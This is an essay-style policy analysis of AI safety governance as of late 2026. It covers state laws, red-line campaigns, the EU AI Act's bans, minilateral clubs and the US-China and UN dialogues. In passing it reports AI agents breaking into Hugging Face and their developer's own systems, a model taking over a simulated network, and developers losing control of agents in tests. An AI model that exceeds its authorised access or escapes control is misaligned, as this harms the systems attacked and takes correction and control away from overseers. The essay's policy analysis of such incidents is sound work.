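Critics can point out that Anthropic backed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, as Particle News reported. Both companies already published frameworks, so much of what the states required was familiar to them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Because companies answer only for harms above 50 casualties, they have no duty under these laws towards someone their chatbot misleads about medicine.

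In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, but the conduct it wanted developers to monitor was limited to getting past "a third party's security controls" and compromising that party's confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an agent taking over only OpenAI's own systems, which California alleges also happened. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

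These laws exempt smaller developers from most of the duties, and trade groups criticised the Illinois bill. Both facts fit poorly with the usual suspicion that big companies want regulation because it imposes costs their smaller rivals can't bear. Large developers may prefer rules they can tolerate, and that preference helped the laws pass. SB 1047 would have required more and never took effect.

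Narrow laws like SB 53 have not stopped states from pursuing everyday harms under other laws. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press.

The critics' case is stronger against a federal bargain in which Congress passes a narrow safety law and cancels broader state laws in return. The June draft would have cancelled California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content, Clubic reported. It contained nothing on algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, deepfakes or young people's mental health, though states could still have addressed some of those issues by regulating how people use AI. Trahan's reworked bill would avoid much of this bargain because state laws stricter than the federal one would remain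 in force.

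## Can fixed red lines stop a demand from being weakened?

Red lines are outright bans on certain AI behaviours or uses. Scientists and campaigners have proposed them since 2024, partly because a ban should be harder for negotiators to weaken than a request for caution. The best-known campaign asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

By early December 2026, fixed red lines had not stopped the demand from being weakened. Many governments had declared that people must keep control of AI, and the EU had banned some AI uses, but no international agreement prohibited the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. The campaigners kept their demand intact, but governments responded with weaker texts.

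### Why "none" is easier to defend than "less"

A principle, a threshold and a red line can all address the same danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. A principle might be that AI should be safe, which gives nobody a test to apply. A threshold would let the developer continue once it had added enough protections. A red line would forbid releasing such a model under any circumstances. The Seoul companies promised thresholds, since they called severe risks intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

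The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why simple rules can hold between opponents. He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These are *focal points*, conspicuous answers that people choose because each expects the other to choose them. Schelling thought bargaining often works the same way. The main enemies in Europe avoided gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, and he pointed out that both sides can recognise a "no gas" rule without discussing it, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

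A demand for "none" appeals to an AI campaign because everyone can understand it, notice a breach and see that a partial concession falls short. A government that asks only for more attention to safety can accept one sentence in a declaration and call it a success.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald showed in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a red line can outlast leaders who dislike it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons had to be destroyed, but they failed. Tannenwald argued that fear of retaliation can't fully explain American restraint, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Later leaders had come to see using nuclear weapons as wrong. The taboo may be weaker than her account suggests, since Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) that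 many Americans would support a nuclear strike if it worked much better than a conventional one.

The comparison between the nuclear taboo and AI red lines has limits. People had seen what happened to Hiroshima before the taboo formed, and nobody can hide a nuclear explosion. The taboo also covers only use, and states went on building the weapons. A ban on use alone would not be enough to prevent loss of control, which can begin while a developer is still training or testing a system.

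A fixed demand can keep major countries out of a treaty. At the final talks on the landmine ban in Oslo in 1997, negotiators refused the exceptions that the United States wanted, including one for Korea. The treaty kept its complete ban, and the United States stayed out. In 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty, but they had to do so publicly because they couldn't reinterpret its words. The absence of the United States and China would harm an AI treaty much more than the US absence harmed the landmine treaty, because nearly all the developers of the most capable models are based in those two countries.

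### What the campaigns asked for

Twenty-four experts signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *AI Safety in China #13* lists their five red lines as autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception.

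Most of their red lines concerned what a system is able to do. For instance, Silicon UK reported, no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses. They also wanted to keep systems from misleading their creators about how likely the systems were to cross another line. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" the next day. The account does not mention any promise to act.

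The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. They asked governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's website. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed.

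The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, as well as several people who have shaped other safeguards, such as Bengio, Maria Ressa, Scott Wiener and Brando Benifei. The Chinese developer Z.ai also signed, though it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

The organisers gave ten examples of possible red lines but endorsed none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That made it easier to recruit signatories, but it also weakened the case for calling the campaign a fixed demand. Governments received a deadline and a type of rule, but no absolute ban on a specific thing that could serve as a focal point.

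A third campaign, a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, did ask for one specific ban. Its signatories want a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would keep the ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support.

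The organisers wrote that they wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute. This fits Schelling's argument, since a focal point works only if people expect others to recognise it. The statement had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026. Its supporters include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement and 5 per cent support for the status quo, the blogger Zvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the institute was campaigning for the ban, and people who agree with a short statement may not have considered the ban's drawbacks.

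The word "superintelligence" has since become less clear. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), American federal agencies must now call all AI "super intelligence", and a White House fact sheet said that China's president had agreed to use the term too. In official American usage, a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on all AI, including chatbots.

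### What governments did by December 2026

The Global Call's organisers suggested that governments endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue produce a list in July. Under their plan, a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers would then open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

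Governments came closest to setting fixed red lines on 21 September, when 22 leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work on an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders did not prohibit anything or say what the thresholds would be. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22.

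Two months after the leaders' call, the Barbados summit opened talks on a framework for managing AI risks. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that companies had promised in Paris on 9 November to provide ways of interrupting their models. This promise comes close to one of the campaign's examples, a ban on systems that people can't shut down. But the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions for it.

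The United States and China have agreed on one red line for catastrophic AI risk. In June 2024 a White House official said that China did not accept the American position that autonomous systems should be kept out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024). Later that year the two countries' leaders agreed that people must keep control of those decisions. This was about as easy a case as campaigners could hope for, because both governments know what a nuclear launch is and neither had to give up a product or a weapon. By contrast, the countries' new hotline for AI incidents has no agreed definition of an incident, as The Tribune pointed out.

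Autonomous weapons are a harder case, where a firm demand did not prevent a weak outcome. Guterres had asked states to start negotiating binding rules by 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, formally proposed doing so. At a UN conference in Geneva in November, governments instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), campaigners said most countries supported work on a treaty and blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The clear demand made the failure easy to see, but it gave supporters no power over the states that opposed it.

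### Do broader coalitions make longer lists?

The table compares the Beijing lines with the Global Call's examples and the practices banned by the EU's AI Act. The top seven rows list the most direct routes to catastrophe, although autonomous weapons and mass manipulation could also cause very large harm.

| Behaviour or use | Beijing, 2024 | Global Call examples | EU bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | No |
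| Major cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying or improving itself without approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seeking power | Yes | No | No |
| Deceiving its developers | Yes | No | No |
| Systems that people can't shut down | No | Yes | No |
| AI control of nuclear launches | No | Yes | No |
| Weapons that kill without human control | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | No | Yes, at large scale | Yes, if it causes significant harm |
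| Mass surveillance or social scoring | No | Yes | Social scoring and some biometric uses |
| Posing as a human | No | Yes | No, only a duty to disclose |
| Sexual abuse images or harm to children | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reading emotions at work or school | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |

All five Beijing lines concern catastrophic risk, compared with five of the Global Call's ten examples and none of the EU's bans. The lists get broader as more people have a say, from 24 specialists to a coalition of children's charities, press groups and scientists, and then to a legislature for 27 countries. This isn't a trend over time, because the European Commission proposed half of the EU's original bans in 2021, before the other two lists existed.

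The Global Call's list may not have grown much either. When the campaign launched, CoinGeek already described mass surveillance and autonomous weapons among its examples. The organisers later reported that six domains came up in every workshop they held: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This list is narrower than the website's examples. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also has chapters on human rights and on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Another group's appeal for a red-lines treaty, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, includes principles on ecology and human devaluation.

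Adding prohibitions to a list does less damage to the catastrophic-risk items than adding topics to a summit agenda, because a new ban on social scoring leaves the wording of a ban on AI-designed pathogens unchanged. But each item brings its own opponents. A government that wants autonomous drones or mass surveillance could reject the whole agreement, including items it would otherwise accept. Separate agreements would avoid this, although the red lines on catastrophic risk might then lose the supporters who joined because of children's safety.

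### Lines that nobody can measure

The Global Call's organisers chose "losing meaningful human control" over "extinction". One explained in the discussion *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates* that early signatories and advisers found control a more concrete idea for policymakers, and that losing it would come before most of the worst outcomes. The choice was probably good politics, but it also let people agree without settling whether control is lost when an agent ignores one instruction, when it breaks into another company, or only when nobody can stop it.

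McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, defines control in a way that an inspector could check. A person has control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and if they have something to lose by not doing so. He wants organisations to name that person and to use or test the means of stopping the system. This could become a red line barring companies from running a frontier agent without a named person who has shown that they can stop it. But the definition tests the organisation more than the agent, and a more capable agent might hide a problem from someone who had passed every drill.

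On 30 November, OpenAI instead proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. It wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of its yardsticks is *perplexity*, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and developers can compare models on the same text. However, a developer can train a model to carry out long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity might not reflect the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

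OpenAI's limits are also thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for both continuing to build AI and limiting superintelligence because they believe AI should empower people and leave them in control. But the limits could move as safeguards improve and people become more capable. A movable limit is easier to correct if it is wrong, but a company under competitive pressure also has a respectable reason to move it, as Anthropic did when it revised its promise to pause.

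### Lines already crossed

If governments agree on a red line after someone has crossed it, they have to ask a company or an army to give something up. The table compares eight of the Global Call's examples with reports from 2025 and 2026.

| Example line | What people reported | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launches | Guterres warned of "potential integration" with command systems | No known case |
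| No killing without human control | Activists say drones have chosen and struck targets themselves in some conflicts | Reportedly |
| No mass surveillance | Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance from a US defence contract | Not by this evidence |
| No manipulation of children | US states are suing OpenAI over alleged harm to children | Alleged |
| No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face; Astra took over a well-defended simulated network | Depends on "release" |
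| No deployment of models that help develop weapons of mass destruction | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices | Unknown |
| No self-improvement without explicit human authorisation | Developers use AI in the research that produces better models | Not as worded |
| No systems that people can't immediately shut down | California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in tests | Depends on "immediately" |

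The other two examples concern superhuman persuasion of large populations and AI that hides its nature from users. The persuasion line would be hard to enforce, because an official would have to show that a system is more persuasive than human experts and that someone used it to manipulate many people at once.

The effect of a red line on cyberattacks depends on its wording. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to be *able* to carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself, and the British test of Astra suggests that some models may now have that ability. The Global Call's example covers only "uncontrolled release", so a company that gives a dangerous model to selected customers could claim to have complied. This narrower scope also makes the line easier to accept.

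The line on self-improvement has a similar gap. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November Anthropic introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic evidently wants to slow this use down, yet the campaign's example would allow it as long as a person had authorised it. One general permission given to a thousand agents might count as authorisation. This fits McKee's description of people giving away control one delegation at a time better than the idea of a red line crossed in a single step.

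These cases also undermine the idea that everyone will notice a breach, since companies were often slow to disclose the 2026 break-ins. A nuclear taboo would be much weaker if governments could find out whether a bomb had been used only by asking the air force. Most AI red lines would need a duty to report incidents as well as a ban.

### The EU's bans

Some AI red lines are already law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally banned eight practices, with effect from 2 February 2025:

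- manipulative techniques that cause significant harm;
- exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- prediction that a person will commit a crime, based only on profiling;
- untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
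- biometric sorting of people to infer traits such as race or religion;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

The police ban shows that a simple red line can acquire exceptions before it becomes law. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public places. National governments wanted exceptions, and the final text lets police use it to look for certain victims, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes. Because of these exceptions, the law also needs rules on who may approve each use.

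But when lawmakers postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems in 2026, they kept the bans, which were already in force, and added to them. The bans required little of most companies, which had no plans for social scoring, so there was less pressure to delay them. Even so, this is the best evidence that a prohibition can survive while softer rules around it are weakened.

The EU AI Act's bans omit catastrophic capabilities mainly because they apply to uses. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, when lawmakers had particular systems in mind, such as station cameras or software that rates citizens. An official can recognise social scoring from what the operator does with the system. But the ability to help design a pathogen is part of a general model that also helps doctors and students, so to ban it the EU would have had to specify how much help a model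 may give.

Criminal law also already covers people who make biological weapons, whereas developers who lose control of an agent usually do so unintentionally. Lawmakers therefore later required companies to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models instead of banning a level of ability. The Act excludes military uses, so nuclear command and autonomous weapons were never candidates for a ban. As a result, Europe's firmest rules cover the harms that are easiest to identify, while each company judges what is acceptable for the harms that could be largest.

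### Too rigid, too early and impossible to check?

Critics of red lines say that a flat ban could block useful work. A model that can explain how a virus infects cells might help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Campaigners can answer that governments should ban deployment without protections, which would leave researchers some access, but a ban with such a condition starts to become a threshold. A better answer is that a ban can be absolute while it is in force and still have a public procedure for amending it. The EU's law, for example, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing.

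The broader complaint is that red lines would stop innovation. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, replied on a panel reported by Communications of the ACM that "unbridled" AI development is not the same as progress. He is right that some innovation isn't worth having, but a regulator can't use that point to decide which model to stop.

Choosing too early is a more serious danger. A government could use up its political capital on a line that soon makes no sense, as might have happened with a 2024 ban on AI improving AI that didn't say what counts as permission. But Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid global progress may only become politically feasible in a crisis, and ministers in a crisis have little time to draft. Campaigners had their examples ready when the break-ins came to light in 2026, yet the leaders who responded still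 chose a principle and undefined thresholds, perhaps because the crisis was too small. The ready wording would also have helped more if campaigners had settled on two or three lines and defended them.

McKee examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as one rule at one point, adopted by one party without waiting for others. This suggests starting with a single modest red line rather than drafting a complete list. Specialist bodies can help choose that line. For example, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has begun listing ways that people could misuse AI in its field.

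The strongest objection to fixed red lines is that compliance is hard to verify. The Global Call's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. They have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the biological convention. A ban on dangerous AI capabilities would have the same weakness without inspectors, because a company can keep a model on its own servers.

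The organisers want an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and think the network of AI safety institutes could help. But an inspectorate would need a legal right of access to models, and for now even the British institute depends on American goodwill for that access.

Some red lines need much less inspection. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that her government should be able to switch off any AI system it buys, and that sellers should have to accept this as a condition of purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung. Barbados can't inspect a laboratory in California, but it can ask a seller to demonstrate the switch and refuse to buy if it doesn't work. But a switch in Barbados wouldn't stop an agent that escapes from the developer's test environment, so the laboratory would still need a separate red line.

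## Do small clubs protect frontier safety better than universal forums?

A *minilateral club* is a small group of states that cooperate on a subject without waiting for universal agreement. In a universal forum, such as the UN General Assembly, every state has a seat. Only a few governments could enforce a red line inside a frontier laboratory, because few have such a laboratory on their territory. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* quotes Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's talks on AI, as saying that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China.

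Clubs have a good record of making rules quickly and getting outsiders to adopt them, as with nuclear exports and money laundering. They are worse at keeping a subject on the agenda. The G7 moved from frontier risks to AI adoption within two years, and the officials who negotiate tariffs also run the US-China talks on AI. Safety is only one of four themes at the UN's forum, but no single government can cancel the forum.

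### Why small groups might do better

The journalist and former Venezuelan minister Moisés Naím argued in *Minilateralism* (2009) that governments should gather the smallest number of countries that can make a large difference to a problem. He thought about 20 would be enough for trade or climate. Other countries could join later if they accepted the founders' rules.

The political scientist David Victor made a similar case in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He argued that progress on climate change was slow partly because nearly 200 governments had to agree in the talks, and he wanted the largest emitters to start on their own. Each would offer to do more if the others did, and members would keep some of the benefits to themselves.

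Those benefits matter because countries rarely stay in a club out of goodwill. The economist William Nordhaus explained why in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of only 2, because most of the benefit goes to others. The country is better off staying out. If club members charge tariffs that cost outsiders 9, joining is worth 2 + 9 = 11, which exceeds the cost of 10, so the country joins. In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, only coalitions that made minimal cuts were stable without such penalties, while a fairly small tariff sustained a large coalition that made deep cuts.

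An AI club could use access to advanced chips in the same way, but Nordhaus's penalty works only if a country can escape it by joining. The United States already restricts China's access to these chips, and China can't regain it by adopting safety rules because Washington wants to keep its lead.

Small groups can also share secrets more safely. Ten governments might exchange test results showing which steps a model has made easier in producing a pathogen, but no sensible government would send those results to all 193 UN member states.

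In *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992), the political scientist Miles Kahler warned against treating size as decisive. He argued that large negotiations can succeed if governments let smaller representative groups do the bargaining, and that great powers had often run universal institutions from the inside. On his account, where the small group sits and whom it answers to matter more than size.

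The first argument for universal forums is legitimacy, since governments resist rules they had no part in making. Seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, left out whole parts of the world, according to the UN advisory body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites the UN's count of 118 countries that had not taken part in any influential AI governance process.

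Countries that matter little to frontier safety now may matter later. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks, so a country that trains no models can still have dangerous ones running on its territory. A club of allies can also provoke other countries into forming a rival club with different rules.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp described a trade-off between breadth and depth, because a demanding agreement deters states from joining and an undemanding one achieves little. They also thought that a single central institution might be slow and brittle, while separate bodies let states choose whichever suits them.

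### How two clubs spread their rules

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. They included France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Soviet Union. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members.

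Outsiders complied mainly because the members controlled the goods. A country that wanted a reactor had to accept international inspection of what it bought, and from 1992 of all its nuclear activities. New suppliers had reason to join because membership brought status and a say over the rules. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to adopt export controls, as the club's members already had.

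The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines made it harder to buy complete plants for producing bomb material, but Pakistan built its own from parts and stolen designs, and Iraq bought ordinary industrial equipment that the original list didn't cover. Small clubs can also neglect their subject. The group's members held no plenary meetings between 1978 and 1991, and extended their controls to such equipment only after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme.

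Developing countries complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group denied them technology they had a right to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their complaint gained force in 2008, when the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Several smaller members resisted and then gave way. China later sold more reactors to Pakistan over other members' objections. The group decides by consensus, which helped keep weak members from undermining its rules but did little to stop the strongest.

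The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had greater reach. The G7 created it in 1989 with 16 members, and it issued 40 recommendations within a year. It now has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

The Financial Action Task Force has no treaty and can't fine anyone. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country went on the milder "grey" list. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to outlaw the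 financing of terrorism.

Passing a law is easier than reducing crime, however. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the whole system affected less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, though this figure is rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn.

Countries outside the task force resented being judged by rules they had not written, and they had evidence of a double standard. In *The Money Laundry* (2011), J. C. Sharman described trying to buy anonymous shell companies and succeeding more often in rich countries such as Britain and the United States than in tax havens. The task force has since acknowledged that its standards also cut some poor people and charities off from banks.

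The Financial Action Task Force took on terrorist financing in 2001, then the financing of weapons of mass destruction, then cryptocurrency. Money laundering stayed on its agenda, probably because each addition used the same tools, such as banks' checks on customers. A body that tests frontier models would need different tools to take on AI's effect on jobs.

### The G7's Hiroshima process

The G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. They moved very fast for diplomacy, agreeing on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit.

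The code lists 11 actions for developers. They should look for risks including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. They should also label AI-generated content, protect personal data and prioritize AI that addresses climate change, health and education. The club's text was therefore already broad, though it was specific about the worst dangers.

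In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that April, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not take part. The published answers make companies easier to compare, but companies set no thresholds in them, and the OECD doesn't audit them to check whether they are true.

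Japan also took the process beyond the G7 by launching a group of 49 supporting countries in May 2024. They endorsed principles they had not written. There was no blacklist and no denial of goods, so joining required little of members and had little effect.

The G7 has only seven members, but its AI agenda still changed. Under Italy in 2024, it worked on AI in the workplace and in government. In June 2025, under Canada, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", about energy and the adoption of AI by public services and small firms. As with the AI summits, a different country leads the G7 each year.

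### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under President Biden. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That motive has little to do with safety, but it may keep the Americans in the talks.

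The new dialogue first met in September, during a round of trade negotiations in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

Days later the two governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese account, describes their subject as "AI-related risks and benefits". Even with only two members, the talks have a published scope that could cover almost any AI issue.

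Bessent described narrower aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, also wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before release.

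The incident channel is the most practical part but still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government first has to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both have to agree on a threshold for telling the other. He also thought the channel would need technical staff. It is of little use if officials first learn of an escape from the news, yet the United States had no general federal duty for companies to report serious incidents, and California's law had missed the Hugging Face break-in.

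Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he gave two very different versions of the agreement. In one, people must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, they must take part before any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included either version, so outsiders cannot tell which one the leaders agreed to.

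China and the United States set the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Their public results before then were a plan for a channel, an oral understanding and an agreement to keep talking.

Putting the dialogue inside the trade talks places it with Bessent and He, who have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly. But it also makes safety something to bargain with. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, under a rule that Bessent's Treasury had helped to write, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China objected, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead.

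Such disputes have halted other US-China talks on unrelated subjects. China suspended climate talks with Washington for several months in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and suspended arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), from the blog of the European Journal of International Law, puts attendance above 4,200. The next session will be in New York in May 2027. The programme had four themes, according to the UN (2026):

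- what AI offers and how it may change societies;
- the gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access to AI;
- safety, security and trust;
- human rights.

Safety shared its theme with the compatibility of different countries' rules, which is mostly a trade and regulatory issue. The UN's recording of the second-day discussion, *Thematic discussion 3*, runs just under three hours. If the other three discussions were as long, safety had at most a quarter of the thematic time. Human oversight of AI came under the human rights theme, and delegates also heard the UN panel present its report, which included warnings about control.

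More than 1,500 people and organisations had sent in written views beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Because governments have the votes, a universal forum can neglect safety even when most of the other groups it consults put it first.

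The two co-chairs, from Estonia and El Salvador, wrote the outcome document, a summary that noted four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two were AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks, and the gap between countries in computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report* shows that civil society groups asked for prohibitions in the summary, including one on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

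The EJIL: Talk! article reviews the national statements and finds very little in them about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Participants were also divided on human rights, which the statement by the main bloc of developing countries did not mention. The article identifies access to AI as the only recurring subject on which governments might make real commitments.

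### Do clubs protect the subject?

| | Hiroshima process | US-China dialogue | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | G7 and the EU; 49 supporters at the launch of the wider group | Two governments | Every UN member state |
| Place of severe risks | Named in the code, among much else | Incidents, testing before release and human control, on Bessent's account | Part of one theme in four |
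| Output | Code of conduct; 20 organisations' reports in 2025 | Plan for an incident channel | Co-chairs' summary |
| Who can redirect it | Each year's president of the G7 | Either government | Many governments together |

The clubs covered frontier risks better than universal forums did, but were worse at sustaining that work. The G7 wrote "self-replicating" models into a code in 2023, and it is hard to imagine 163 delegations agreeing on that in five months. But its later presidents chose other subjects. The ten-member network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name, and in September 2026 one member's government cut off another member's access to new models.

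A two-government dialogue is the extreme case because it ends if either side leaves. Suppose each government has a 0.9 chance of wanting to continue in any year, independently of the other. The chance that both do is 0.81, so the chance that the talks last five years is 0.81^5, or about 0.35. A club that can continue after a member leaves is more likely to last, but a frontier safety club without the United States would lose most of the developers it exists to monitor.

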